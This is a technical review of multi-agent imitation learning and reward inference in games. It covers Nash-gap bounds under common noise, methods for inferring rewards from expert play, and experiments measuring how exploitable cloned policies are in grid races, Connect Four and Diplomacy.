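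Training is harder when the population changes with the policy. When the population is fixed, an adversarial method can improve the policy under its learned reward with ordinary single-player reinforcement learning. If everyone's policy changes together, the learner also has to account for how each change moves the population. This is mean-field control, the problem of finding the policy that serves everyone best if everyone adopts it. The learned reward is only a tool for finding differences from the experts, so maximising it doesn't make the imitators socially optimal.

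Ramponi and colleagues leave the design of a practical algorithm to future work. Their formulation minimises the worst-case difference between the learned policy and the experts. Standard adversarial methods rely on swapping the order of the minimisation over policies and the maximisation that finds the worst case. That swap may not be valid here, because a mixture of two achievable occupancy measures may not be achievable by any policy.

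A smaller factor also doesn't mean that less accurate copying is enough. In the trap game, the exponential growth occurs when the cloning error turns into occupancy error. To keep the occupancy error down to 0.01, the imitators could take the wrong action only about twice in a million times. Practising with the whole population reveals this problem, but the learner still has to correct it.

### Shocks that affect everyone

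So far, the population has followed a predictable path. The experts always face the same distribution at a given step, so a policy that depends only on the time and the player's own state can reproduce their behaviour. Lambrecht and Laurière study games with common noise, meaning random events that affect the whole population at once. For example, a politician's statement can move a financial market, and the weather affects every renewable energy producer in a region. The distribution at a given step can then vary widely, so players need to respond to the one they actually face.

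A population-aware policy takes the current distribution as an input, along with the player's own state. Without the distribution, a population-unaware policy can only learn the experts' average response.

Suppose a random event leaves 70% of people at one of two beaches and 30% at the other, with each beach equally likely to be the crowded one. Everyone then decides whether to stay or move, and loses points equal to the share of the population that ends up at their beach. The experts at the crowded beach move with probability 2/7 and the others stay, which splits the population evenly. People then lose 0.5 points at either beach, so nobody can gain by choosing differently.

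A population-unaware imitator learns that people at a given beach move 20% of the time on average. If everyone follows this rule, 62% of people end up at the previously crowded beach and 38% at the other. The average loss is then 0.53 points, but someone who always heads for the emptier beach loses 0.38, which is 0.15 less. More data wouldn't help, because 20% is the true average. If only one person uses this imitator and the rest are experts, that person does no worse than the experts, because the loss is 0.5 at both beaches whatever the imitator does.

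### Two questions and four bounds

Lambrecht and Laurière bound how far the imitator policy is from a Nash equilibrium if everyone uses it, and how much reward a single player loses by using it among experts. Their bounds include a third Lipschitz constant, L_E, which measures how strongly players react to changes in the population distribution. If two population distributions differ by x in total, a player's action probabilities differ by at most L_E·x on average.

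The cloning error compares the imitator's actions with the experts' in the states and crowds the experts encounter. The occupancy error compares a population of imitators with a population of experts under the same random events. Both are averages over the common noise, taken at the step where the average is largest. Each entry in the table is the factor that multiplies the error.

| Quantity | Factor for cloning error | Factor for occupancy error |
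|---|---|---|
| Reward lost by one imitator among experts | r_max H² | r_max [ (1 + L_E)H + (L_P + L_E)H² ] |
| Nash gap when everyone is an imitator | r_max H² + 2[ L_r + r_max(1 + L_E) ] (1 + L_P + L_E)^H / (L_P + L_E)² | (r_max + 2L_r + 3r_max L_E)H + 3r_max(L_P + L_E)H² |

If L_E is zero, the factors for the Nash gap reduce to those of Ramponi and colleagues. Otherwise, L_E is added to L_P in the growth factor, because an error in the population distribution changes how players act, which makes the next distribution more wrong. This happens even if the dynamics don't depend on the population.

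Suppose r_max and L_r are 1, and L_P and L_E are 0.25. The factors are then:

| Quantity and type of error | H = 10 | H = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost reward, from cloning error | 100 | 900 |
| Lost reward, from occupancy error | 63 | 488 |
| Nash gap, from cloning error | 1,138 | 3.45 million |
| Nash gap, from occupancy error | 188 | 1,463 |

With a cloning error of 0.001 over 10 steps, one imitator among experts loses at most 0.1 points, and when everyone is an imitator, nobody can gain more than about 1.1 points by deviating. Over 30 steps, the same error limits the lost reward to 0.9 points, but the bound on the Nash gap, the most a player can gain by deviating, rises to about 3,450 points. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, no player can gain more than 60 points in 30 steps anyway, so this bound is informative only if the cloning error is below about 0.000017.

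Lambrecht and Laurière conclude that performance is robust but equilibrium recovery is fragile. Their bound for cloning establishes that performance is robust in the case they study, even if the rewards or dynamics don't change smoothly with the population. But a large upper bound on the Nash gap can't establish that equilibrium recovery is fragile, because the true gap may be much smaller. The trap game with a railing is better evidence of fragility, because the gap there grows exponentially.

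The two questions also differ in the population they assume, which is experts for reward and imitators for equilibrium. In the original trap game, if everyone adopts the imitator, the average loss in reward grows exponentially even though a deviator gains little. So part of the difference between the two sets of bounds comes from how many players are replaced, not from whether the goal is reward or equilibrium.

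Whether errors grow also depends on whether people avoid crowds or follow them. Avoiding crowds, as the experts on the two beaches do, reduces an imbalance, while following them increases it. The Lipschitz constants measure only the strength of a reaction, not its direction, so the bounds are the same in both cases. They may therefore greatly overestimate the error for traffic in which drivers steer away from jams.

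The guarantees are also limited to deviators who react to the crowd no more sharply than L_E allows. Like Tang and colleagues' bounds for finite games, they don't show how many demonstrations a learner needs.

### Experiments with and without awareness of the population

Lambrecht and Laurière compared population-aware and population-unaware imitators in three games:

- In a two-state game, players choose between two alternatives that suffer from congestion. A random force that depends on the current population sometimes overrides their choices.
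- In the beach bar game, players move around a circle of 20 positions for 50 steps. They want to be near the bar but away from crowds, and the bar loses its appeal when more than 10% of the population is there. Random events move everyone at a given position together.
- In the nightclub game, players move around the same circle for 30 steps, but they want to be near one another and near one of two clubs. If more than 10% of the population is at a player's preferred club, the player heads for the other. Each random event moves the people at two neighbouring positions.

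For each game, the experiments covered 25 combinations of settings, such as how often shocks occur and how much players dislike crowds. The whole procedure, including computing the experts' policy, was repeated five times for each combination. The measurements were the imitators' cloning and occupancy errors, the reward of one imitator among experts, and the Nash gap. The change in reward and the Nash gap were also divided by the size of the experts' expected reward so that different settings could be compared.

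In the two-state game, both imitators learned from 2,000 recorded games with 100 players each. The unaware imitator used the share of players who chose each action in each state at each step. The aware imitator did the same but gave more weight to records in which the population was similar to the current one. In the other two games, both imitators were neural networks trained on simulated groups of 1,000 experts, and only the aware network received the population distribution as an input.

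Lambrecht and Laurière present the scores as charts and report that the population-aware imitator did better in all three games, in every setting they tested. The size of its advantage varied considerably with the settings, and its advantage in reward was less clear in the nightclub game. When they changed the crowd that the policies faced, the aware imitator changed its actions much as the expert did, while the unaware imitator kept playing the experts' average response, like the one on the two beaches.

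These results are good evidence that an imitator needs to observe the population when shocks make it unpredictable, but weaker evidence about how errors grow. Only the two-state game has dynamics that depend on the population. In the beach bar and nightclub games, the population does not affect how players move, so L_P is zero. The rewards in these two games also jump when a bar or club passes its 10% limit, which violates the smoothness assumption behind the bounds on the Nash gap.

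The experiments also don't test whether occupancy matching is better than cloning, because both imitators learn by copying the experts' actions and the occupancy error is only a measurement. Testing Ramponi and colleagues' proposal would require a third imitator, trained so that a whole population of imitators moves like the experts.

The experts in the two larger games are approximations. Lambrecht and Laurière computed them with 40 rounds of fictitious play, using a neural network for each best response. They then trained a single network to reproduce the population's average movement over those rounds. This training matches where people are but not which actions they take. In the beach bar game, where moving loses points, a network could reproduce the right crowds while making unnecessary moves. Some of the Nash gap measured for an imitator could therefore come from the expert it copied.

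## Would inferring the experts' rewards solve the problem?

A learner that only copies behaviour has no examples to copy in states where it hasn't seen the experts act. If it knew the players' rewards and how the game moves between states, it could compute an equilibrium for the whole game, including the replies to deviations that the recordings lack. The navigation company doesn't know what its drivers value, but it can infer something about this from the routes they follow. Inferring rewards from play is called inverse game theory, or multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning if the game has many states.

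Knowing the rewards would have other uses. The company could predict how drivers would use a road that doesn't exist yet. A learner could try to improve on experts whose replies are poor, such as the large firm that would start a price war if a small firm entered its market.

### Many rewards explain the same play

A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any expert demonstrations, because no agent can gain by deviating. But this reward is useless, because it makes every policy an equilibrium of the inferred game.

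Excluding this reward doesn't remove the ambiguity. Recordings of constant cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma also fit a game in which a player gets a reward of 3 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, whatever the other player does. The best policy in that game is to cooperate in every state, even after a defection. A learner that infers these rewards can choose an action in the state it never saw, but it always cooperates, so a defector can exploit it in the true game.

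Altruism could produce the same recordings. Suppose each player values the other's payoff as much as its own. If the other player cooperates, cooperating is then worth 6 and defecting 5; if the other player defects, they are worth 5 and 2. Cooperation is therefore a dominant strategy and needs no threat to sustain it. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, treat altruism and a player's own reward as separate quantities to infer, but constant cooperation alone isn't enough to distinguish the two.

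To check whether a proposed reward fits, the learner has to know what an expert would have earned by deviating, which depends on how the other experts would have replied. If the recordings don't include those replies, the learner has to guess them, and which rewards fit depends on the guess.

### How the main methods choose

Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, avoid committing to a single reward. They study games with one round, in which each player's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the outcome. In their example, seven drivers choose routes home, and the features are travel time, distance, fuel and time spent stopped. The learner knows the features but not the weights w. It looks for a distribution σ over joint actions such that

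R(σ, w) ≤ R(σᴱ, w) for every w,

where R(σ, w) is the most that any player could gain by deviating if the weights were w. Whatever the drivers care about, they then have no more reason to depart from σ than from the experts' behaviour. Waugh and colleagues call this strong rationality. It is the requirement that the regret gap never exceeds zero for any reward in the family, stated 13 years before Tang and colleagues studied the regret gap in Markov games.

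The condition covers infinitely many weights, but it reduces to a finite set of linear constraints. Each deviation changes the average features of the outcome. Under σ, this change must be a weighted average of the changes that deviations cause under the recorded behaviour. Many distributions usually satisfy these constraints, so the method picks the one with the highest entropy, which is the closest to uniform.

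With K features and |Φ| possible deviations, about (2/ε²) · log(2|Φ|K/δ) recorded outcomes are enough to guarantee, with probability 1 − δ, that regret under the true weights stays within a margin of the experts' regret. The margin is proportional to ε and to the size of the weights.

The features make so few recordings sufficient. If every joint action had its own feature, strong rationality would force σ to reproduce the recorded frequencies exactly, by the same argument as in Tang and colleagues' Theorem 4.1. The seven drivers have four routes each, which gives 16,384 joint choices, but Waugh and colleagues came close to their best accuracy with 16 observations. Counting outcomes took about 10,000 observations to become more accurate than their method. When they predicted what drivers would do after the city built a new road, their prediction error (log-loss) was 3.1, compared with 4.2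 for a logistic model, 6.8 for uniform guessing and about 2.7 for the true distribution.

This success doesn't extend directly to missing replies, because a one-round game has no replies. One could treat a complete policy for a longer game as a single action, but a recording doesn't show what that policy would have done in states the players never reached.

Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the reward that makes the recorded actions most likely. This requires a model of how rewards lead to behaviour. In theirs, the players take turns to redraw their actions, and a player is more likely to choose an action the more it would earn given the others' current actions. The joint behaviour on which this process settles is their equilibrium. If ω stands for the parameters of the rewards, the objective is

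max over ω of E[ Σ log πᵢ(aᵢ | a₋ᵢ, s; ω) ],

where the sum runs over players and steps. The method trains a classifier to distinguish recorded actions from learned ones and reads the reward off the classifier.

With unlimited recordings, this objective leads to the same parameters as maximising the likelihood of the joint actions. This guarantee assumes that the experts play the only equilibrium of this noisy kind, and it doesn't limit how much a player could gain by deviating. Freihaut and colleagues add that the regularisation that makes the equilibrium unique also means that, strictly speaking, it is no longer a Nash equilibrium.

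The method also handles a harmless ambiguity in the reward. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a player's reward at each step, for any function Φ of the state, changes the player's discounted total only by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. No policy can affect that amount, so the equilibria stay the same. Yu and colleagues model such terms separately to keep them from distorting the estimated reward.

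In a simulated game where one agent tries to reach a target and an adversary tries to stop it, the inferred rewards had an average correlation of 0.69 with the true ones, compared with 0.44 for an earlier adversarial method. But a high correlation doesn't ensure that the incentives are right. For example, the inferred payoffs for a single round of the prisoner's dilemma might be 4.5 for cooperating with a cooperator, 1 for cooperating with a defector, 4 for defecting against a cooperator, and 0.5 for defecting against a defector. Across these four outcomes, the correlation with the true payoffs is 0.85, but the inferred payoffs make cooperating the dominant strategy when it should be defecting.

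*Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2021) splits the problem into one single-player problem per expert. Each problem holds the other experts' policies fixed and looks for a reward that explains the remaining player's behaviour. This keeps the computation manageable and still satisfies strong rationality, so the guarantee again concerns regret. However, each problem leaves out the reward the player would get if the others used different policies, and Fu and colleagues found that the inferred rewards can miss much of the structure of the game.

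Inferring rewards worked better in auctions, where the learned rewards carried over to new settings. Prior knowledge of the auction's rules helps. If the winner pays the second-highest bid, the rules determine everything about a bidder's reward except what the item is worth to that bidder, and the bids reveal that.

Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, minimise the gain from deviating directly. Their objective is

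min over θ, max over π′ of Σᵢ [ Vᵢ(πᵢ′, πᴱ₋ᵢ; θ) − Vᵢ(πᴱ; θ) ],

where θ are the parameters of the rewards. One side of this contest proposes rewards under which the experts look rational, and the other searches for deviations that would have paid. If the result is zero, the experts' policies are an equilibrium under θ. The computation takes polynomial time in a large class of games, even though finding an equilibrium from scratch can be intractable, because the learner already has the equilibrium and only has to find rewards that fit it.

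The guarantee concerns regret under the inferred reward, not the true one, and the difference can be large. Goktas and colleagues tried to infer buyers' budgets and tastes in 500 simulated markets where buyers had linear preferences. The observed behaviour was nearly an equilibrium under the inferred parameters, with an average exploitability of 0.012, but the method recovered the true parameters in only 12% of the markets.

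It also needs a simulator that can run any deviation against the experts' policies, which requires knowing how the experts would respond. A variant needs only recordings of play and infers the policies along with the rewards. This variant can predict well. On Spanish electricity prices, its squared error was half that of a standard statistical forecast. But in the prisoner's dilemma, "always cooperate" combined with rewards that make cooperation best would satisfy its objective perfectly.

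| Method | What it optimises | What the guarantee concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Waugh and colleagues | Entropy, with regret no higher than the experts' under any weights | Regret under the true reward, in one-round games |
| Yu and colleagues | Likelihood of the recorded actions | Likelihood, with unlimited recordings |
| Fu and colleagues | One reward per player, with the other experts fixed | Regret, through strong rationality |
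| Goktas and colleagues | Smallest gain from deviating from the experts' policies | Regret under the inferred reward |

### The set of all rewards that fit

Instead of choosing one reward, a learner can try to describe all of them. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the feasible reward set as every reward function under which

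Vᵢ(πᴱ; s) ≥ Vᵢ(πᵢ′, πᴱ₋ᵢ; s)

for every player i, every state s and every alternative policy πᵢ′. The value here is what the player expects to earn from state s onwards. The definition presupposes that the learner knows the experts' policies in every state.

It also requires the experts' equilibrium to be subgame perfect. If the equilibrium depends on a threat the experts wouldn't want to carry out, the true reward isn't in the set. A learner using this definition would conclude from the large firm's plan to start a price war that the firm earns at least as much from a price war as from sharing the market.

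Even in very small games, the set contains rewards that change the nature of the game. Freihaut and Ramponi use the stag hunt, in which two hunters can go for a stag or a hare. Suppose each earns 3 if both choose the stag, 1 if both choose the hare and nothing if they split up. The experts always choose the stag. The only conditions this places on the rewards are that neither player would earn more by switching to the hare alone. What a player earns when the other one hunts hare appears in neither of that player's conditions, so it can be anything. The following rewards are therefore feasible:

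| | Player 2 hunts stag | Player 2 hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 hunts stag | 2, 2 | −1, 2 |
| Player 1 hunts hare | 2, −1 | −10, −10 |

In this game it is also an equilibrium for player 1 to hunt stag and player 2 to hunt hare. If a learner computes this equilibrium and uses it in the true game, neither player earns anything, and player 2 could gain 3 by switching to stag, which is the largest Nash gap the true payoffs allow. A clone of the experts would have hunted stag every time, with a Nash gap of zero, so inferring a reward can give a worse result than copying the experts' behavior.

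Freihaut and Ramponi consider narrowing the set of possible rewards to those that preserve all the equilibria of the original game. But the recordings show only one equilibrium, and computing even one in a general game may be intractable.

More data gives a more precise estimate of the feasible set's boundary but does not make the set smaller. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, determine how much data this estimate takes in two-player games with one round. If the experts are in an exact equilibrium, no fixed amount is enough in every case. An action that an expert never takes may be far worse than the ones it does take, but by the indifference principle, an action it takes once in a million plays must be exactly as good as the others it takes. A thousand recorded plays would probably look the same in both cases.

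The problem becomes solvable if every action that the experts use has at least some known minimum probability, or if the learner looks for rewards under which their behaviour is only approximately an equilibrium. With a tolerance of α and n actions per player, the best possible method needs on the order of

(n + log(1/δ)) / (ε²α)

rounds to estimate the set to within a small error ε. Tightening the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore takes ten times as much data. Barbara and colleagues warn that equilibria computed from inferred payoffs can still do arbitrarily badly in the original game.

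### What randomness reveals

Experts who always choose the best action show which action is best but not by how much. Freihaut and Ramponi therefore study entropy-regularised games, where better actions are more likely but every action has some chance. Recorded action frequencies then contain information about the size of incentives, because the logarithm of the ratio between two actions' probabilities, multiplied by the player's temperature, equals the difference between their average earnings against the other player's policy.

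In the stag hunt with temperatures of 2 and 1, the players hunt stag 78.4% and 89.4% of the time. Let x be the advantage of the stag when the other player hunts stag, and y the advantage of the hare when the other player hunts hare. The learner gets one equation from each player's frequencies:

0.894x − 0.106y = 2.58

0.784x − 0.216y = 2.14.

The solution is x = 3 and y = 1, the true values. The learner still doesn't know the payoffs, but in this game the two differences determine the equilibria.

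This works because the learner knows both temperatures, the temperatures differ, and the players have the same payoffs. If their payoffs may differ, each player's frequencies give one equation with two unknowns. Player 1's frequencies then also fit x = 2.76 and y = −1, and in that game hunting stag is always better. Freihaut and Ramponi show that, in general, the learner can recover only what an action earns on average against the other player's current policy. But a new equilibrium, or a response to a deviation, depends on what actions earn against other policies.

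The experts' rewards can be identified up to a constant in zero-sum games where the reward is one term for player 1's action plus another for player 2's. But that structure removes most of the difficulty, because in a single round of such a game, each player's best action doesn't depend on what the other does.

Freihaut and Ramponi also rely on regularisation to leave only one equilibrium. Regularisation makes each player's best response unique, but a coordination game can still have several equilibria unless the temperature is high enough. With both temperatures at 0.2, the stag hunt has one regularised equilibrium in which both players almost always hunt stag and another in which both hunt hare about 99% of the time.

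### From an error in the reward to the Nash gap

If the inferred reward is accurate everywhere, the equilibrium computed from it is safe. Suppose the learner knows the transitions and its reward is never wrong by more than ε in any state for any joint action. It computes an equilibrium of the inferred game, where nobody gains by deviating. Moving to the true rewards can raise the value of a deviation by at most ε/(1−γ) and lower the value of obeying by the same amount. Hence

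NashGap(π) ≤ 2ε/(1−γ).

This follows from a lemma of Freihaut and Ramponi, which also allows for errors in the transitions. With γ = 0.9, a reward error of 0.05 limits the Nash gap to 1. But the error has to be small wherever a deviating player could go, and fitting the experts' behaviour doesn't ensure this. The rewards in the alternative stag hunt fit that behaviour perfectly but are wrong by 11 when both players hunt hare.

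Even in regularised games, where experts try every action, small mistakes in estimating their policies can become large errors in the reward. In Freihaut and Ramponi's bound for two players, the error in player 1's reward when player 2 takes action b is proportional to

1 / ( ν(b | s) ν̂(b | s) ),

where ν is player 2's policy and ν̂ is the learner's estimate of it. Suppose player 2 takes b 10% of the time, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the estimated policy is wrong by 0.01 in total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any set of actions. The bound then allows a reward error of about 1. With γ = 0.9, that permits a Nash gap of 20, the largest possible. Rare actions cause the same difficulty here as rare states do in cloning.

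The number of samples the guarantee requires grows as 1/Δ⁴, where Δ is the smallest probability of any action. If that probability is 1%, this factor alone is 100 million. The guarantee also requires the learner to sample every combination of state and joint action and to estimate the experts' policies in every state. But a learner that can observe the experts in every state can recover their equilibrium by copying them, without inferring any rewards. Inferring rewards is more useful when the game is about to change, for instance because the city is building a new road, since the old replies may no longer be right.

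### The right reward and the wrong equilibrium

Suppose the learner has found the true rewards of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It can then compute that defecting in both states is an equilibrium. Two imitators that play this equilibrium have a Nash gap of zero but earn 10 each, whereas the experts earn 30.

The recordings can rule this out. If the learner considers only equilibria that agree with the experts in recorded states, its imitators must cooperate while trust lasts, and it can use the rewards to work out how severely they must punish a defection. Neither the rewards nor the recordings are enough alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, the learner doesn't need to restrict its choice of equilibrium this way, because every equilibrium guarantees a given player the same reward.

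Equilibrium selection also matters before the learner infers any rewards, because the same behaviour implies different rewards under different assumptions about the kind of equilibrium being played. *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lin, Adams and Beling, 2018) treats five such assumptions as separate problems, ranging from cooperative play to Nash equilibrium.

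Several equilibria may match the recordings but differ in unrecorded states. Suppose the recordings contain no case of two cars meeting at a narrow bridge. Either car could go first, and both arrangements are equilibria under the same rewards. A company that directs every car can choose either one, but a single car among the experts has to know which one they use. It can't determine this from the rewards, as Lerer and Peysakhovich found with driving conventions.

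Better replies can also conflict with the recorded behaviour. Given the large firm's true rewards, a learner can calculate that sharing the market earns more than a price war, but planning to share would give the small firm a reason to enter. The learner therefore has to keep the price war as its reply or give up the recorded equilibrium.

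## How is distance from equilibrium measured, and what have experiments found?

Researchers who build a test game know its rewards, so they can hide them from the learner during training and use them afterwards to calculate how much a player could gain by deviating from the learned policies. This calculation is exact in small games, but in large ones researchers have to train an opponent to look for weaknesses, and it may miss some.

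### Solving for the best deviation

If player 2's imitator never changes its policy π₂, player 1 faces a single-player problem. Freihaut and colleagues solve it with value iteration, a standard method that starts with a guess V(s) of what player 1 can earn from each state and repeatedly replaces it with

V(s) ← maxₐ Σ_b π₂(b | s) [ r₁(s, a, b) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′) ].

The inner sum runs over the next states s′. Each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ.

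For the imitator that always cooperates in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with γ = 0.9, the estimate of what a deviator can earn starts at 0 and rises to 5 after one sweep, 9.5 after two and 49.5 after 44. It approaches 50, and an obedient player earns 30, so the Nash gap is 20. In general, researchers repeat the calculation for every player and take the largest gain.

Value iteration can find a player's best deviation without trying each one, because the best move in a state doesn't depend on how the player got there. In the race on a three-by-three grid, each player has about 2 × 10⁴³ possible deviations, but a sweep compares only 288 combinations of state and move.

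### The gap of one policy and the smallest possible gap

Bergerault and colleagues' hardness result may seem to contradict this, but it concerns a different quantity. Suppose a researcher knows the game and the size of the imitators' occupancy error, ε, but not their policies. The smallest Nash gap they could have is

m(G, ε) = min NashGap(π),

where the minimum runs over all equilibria πᴱ of the game G and all policies π for which ‖ρ_π − ρ_πᴱ‖₁ = ε. Bergerault and colleagues prove that computing m is PPAD-hard, which means that it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a two-player game. This holds even for games with a single round.

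Their proof shows how a procedure that computes m would reveal an equilibrium. The proof first computes m for the original game, then takes one action at a time, replaces its payoffs with a constant lower than any other payoff in the game, and recomputes m. If m rises, the action belongs to the equilibrium being sought. If it doesn't, the low payoffs stay in place for the remaining steps. With n actions per player, 2n + 1 runs of the procedure identify the actions that an approximate equilibrium uses. Bergerault and colleagues show that finding those actions is itself PPAD-hard.

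Researchers can still measure a particular imitator's distance from equilibrium. If the imitator always chooses rock, for example, they can find the best reply by comparing the payoffs of rock, paper and scissors against it. They need the policy itself because the hardness result rules out an efficient general way to compute the best-case gap from an error score.

### Training an opponent in a large game

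Connect Four has more than 4 × 10¹² positions, too many for Viano and colleagues to calculate an exact best response to a learned policy. The usual alternative is to hold the imitators fixed and train an opponent against them by reinforcement learning. If the trained opponent plays π̃ᵢ, then

Vᵢ(π̃ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π) ≤ NashGap(π),

because the best response earns at least as much as π̃ᵢ. Apart from sampling error, the opponent's gain is therefore a lower bound on the Nash gap. If it gains 0.3, the Nash gap is at least 0.3. If it gains nothing, the gap could still be large.

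For example, suppose the only profitable deviation requires 20 particular choices in a row, each between two actions, and gives no reward until the end. An opponent that explores at random finds it about once in a million games. In a training run of 100,000 games, the opponent would probably never find it, and the imitator would wrongly appear safe from exploitation.

Testing with several different opponents is better than testing with one, because the largest of their gains is still a lower bound on what an opponent could gain. Researchers then need to measure the best opponent's gain again in new games, since the best score among many attempts is partly luck. Similarly, if a navigation company pays drivers to look for shortcuts, whatever they save is a lower bound on what a driver could gain.

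### Small games with controlled coverage

In games small enough for exact measurement, researchers have mainly tested whether deviation coverage predicts when cloning fails. Freihaut and colleagues did this in May 2025 with a seven-state version of their zero-sum game with an unvisited junction. Each player has three actions, and γ is 0.9. Play passes through the junction in one equilibrium and avoids it in another. Mixtures of the two are also equilibria, so the researchers could vary coverage without using worse experts. Coverage was best when the experts gave the two equilibria equal weight, and the deviation coefficient was infinite when they always avoided the junction.

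The results are averages over 1,000 runs. When the experts never visited the junction, cloning failed no matter how many demonstrations it received, while MURMAIL, which queries the experts in states where its policy differs from theirs, still reduced the Nash gap. When the experts' play covered the states well, cloning needed less expert data than MURMAIL. Cloning also converged faster in a randomly generated game with ten states, where play was equally likely to start in any state.

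Freihaut and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept. They built the seven-state game to make cloning fail, so the experiment shows that the mechanism works as predicted but not how often real games contain such a junction. It also doesn't test their claim that knowing the transitions can't help, because they simplified the part of the game that the claim depends on.

Their October 2025 experiment uses the three-state pennies game with simpler payoffs. In the pennies state, player 1 has a safe action, which always earns 1, and a risky action, which earns 0 or −12 depending on player 2's choice. The expert always plays safe there. A clone that has never seen the state picks each action half the time, so player 2 can enter the state and make the risky action earn −12, which leaves the clone with an average of (1 − 12)/2 = −5.5. A single demonstration in that state corrects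 the clone completely.

Freihaut and colleagues varied how often the state appeared in the demonstrations. If it appears with probability p, then C_max is 1/p and the clone's expected loss after N demonstrations is 5.5(1 − p)ᴺ. For ten demonstrations this gives:

| Chance that a demonstration includes the state | C_max | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.005 |
| 25% | 4 | 0.31 |
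| 0% | Infinite | 5.5 |

The 100 simulated runs showed the same pattern. The coefficient that counts only rational deviations was the same in all four cases, so it couldn't have predicted the differences. But the outcome depends almost entirely on how long the learner takes to see one state. Since one example is enough, the experiment can't test how the amount of data needed grows when experts randomise.

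### The race on a grid

The three-by-three grid is a more natural test because nobody designed it to make behavior cloning fail. Freihaut and colleagues started both players three steps from the goal. One set of experts followed a single equilibrium, and another mixed several equilibria, which made them visit more states.

In both cases, the clone's Nash gap stayed constant as the number of demonstrations grew. The gap was lower with the mixed experts, whose records covered more states, but still didn't approach zero. MURMAIL's and MAIL-WARM's gaps both fell, and MAIL-WARM needed far fewer expert answers. These results support the theory's central prediction in a game with only 72 states and an ordinary objective.

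The comparison between the interactive algorithms is less conclusive because the researchers tested versions of both that the proofs don't cover. They gave MURMAIL a large learning rate and averaged 100 answers in each update. For MAIL-WARM, they replaced the exploration algorithm in the proof with Q-learning, a simpler method, and ran it for 100 iterations per exploration problem.

The experiments also suggest that the guarantees are very pessimistic. For a gap of 0.1, the formula for MAIL-WARM gives 2 × 10¹⁶ expert answers, far more than the laptop that ran the experiments could have collected. One reason the guarantees are pessimistic is that many states can't be reached. For instance, if an expert always takes the same path to the goal, its opponent can't force it into a corner off that path.

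Viano and colleagues used the same kind of race to separate the effect of the data from the effect of the features. Cloning had failed with the 80 relational features, even from 500 recorded games. With the same features, their interactive algorithm brought the Nash gap close to zero, and faster than with a separate feature for every state and move. The relational features could therefore represent good play, and cloning failed because it lacked examples of good play in the right states.

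Bergerault and colleagues used a game of tag to test their bound rather than a learning method. They made copies of the equilibrium with random noise added and, for each level of cloning error, recorded the largest Nash gap among the copies with at most that error. This gap probably underestimates the worst case, because random noise spreads mistakes across all states, while the most exploitable imitator would make them where a deviator gains most.

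### Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect Four

Viano and colleagues used perfect solvers as experts for both games. Tic-Tac-Toe has only 765 distinct legal positions when rotations and reflections count as the same, so they could calculate the Nash gap exactly. A neural network trained to clone the solver's games did not reduce the gap, but DQN-Explore-BC, their exploration algorithm for neural networks, did. Cloning probably failed because the solver's games leave out most positions, which arise only after mistakes that perfect players never make.

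In Connect Four, the player who moves first can always win. Viano and colleagues tested learned policies for that player against an approximate best responder that uses a solver's evaluations. While in a losing position, this opponent chooses randomly among inferior moves that don't lose at once, to lead the learner into unfamiliar positions. Once the learner makes a mistake that gives the responder a winning position, the responder plays perfectly. The other opponents choose moves at random but favour those the solver rates highly, and this preference weakens as the noise level rises.

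| Opponent | Games won by the clone | Games won by DQN-Explore-BC |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate best responder | 0% | 21% |
| Solver with noise level 1 | 0% | 32% |
| Noise level 2 | 5% | 60% |
| Noise level 3 | 21% | 81% |
| Noise level 4 | 40% | 92% |
| Noise level 5 | 54% | 97% |

The clone of a perfect player won barely half its games against an opponent that moved almost at random. Exploration helped a lot, but it didn't recover an equilibrium. A perfect first player earns the equilibrium reward of 1 per game. DQN-Explore-BC wins 21% of its games, so it earns at most 0.21 on average, even if it draws all the others. It therefore falls short of the equilibrium reward by at least 0.79, and the clone falls short by at least 1.

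These results also show how much a test's outcome depends on the opponent. Testing DQN-Explore-BC only at noise level 5 would have shown it winning 97% of its games. Testing only against the solver could also mislead, as Viano and colleagues point out, because a clone can memorise how perfect games go and still fail when its opponent plays something unusual.

Deliberate exploration isn't always necessary. On a five-by-five grid, collecting expert answers after random moves worked slightly better than DQN-Explore-BC. In another game, the dangerous state could be reached only through one particular sequence of moves, which random play would find about once in 128 attempts. Random exploration did poorly there, while DQN-Explore-BC reached a gap of zero.

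### Imitators in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a much larger game, and its imitation-learning agents include networks trained on human games. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) reports an attempt to measure the exploitability of SearchBot, an agent that searches for good moves before it acts. Search agents can take several seconds per move, so training an opponent against them is slow. The researchers therefore trained a clone on records of SearchBot playing against itself, then trained an opponent to exploit the clone.

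The trained opponent scored at least 42% of the points against the clone. Seven copies of the same agent would average one-seventh each, or about 14%, so a player could gain at least 28 percentage points by deviating. This gain is averaged over the seven starting positions, so the gain from the best position is at least as large.

This is strong evidence that a clone can be very exploitable in a large game. It doesn't show how much of that exploitability came from cloning, because SearchBot may have had weaknesses of its own. The researchers thought SearchBot was almost certainly less exploitable than its clone, but they didn't train an opponent against it. To estimate the regret gap, they would have needed the scores of opponents trained against each.

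They also attacked a network trained on human games. For both targets, they used a sampling temperature of 0.5 because it made the human-trained network least exploitable. This temperature makes an agent choose its most likely moves more often than its training data would suggest. So an imitator's Nash gap can depend on how it samples moves as well as on what it has learned, perhaps because a lower temperature removes rare blunders.

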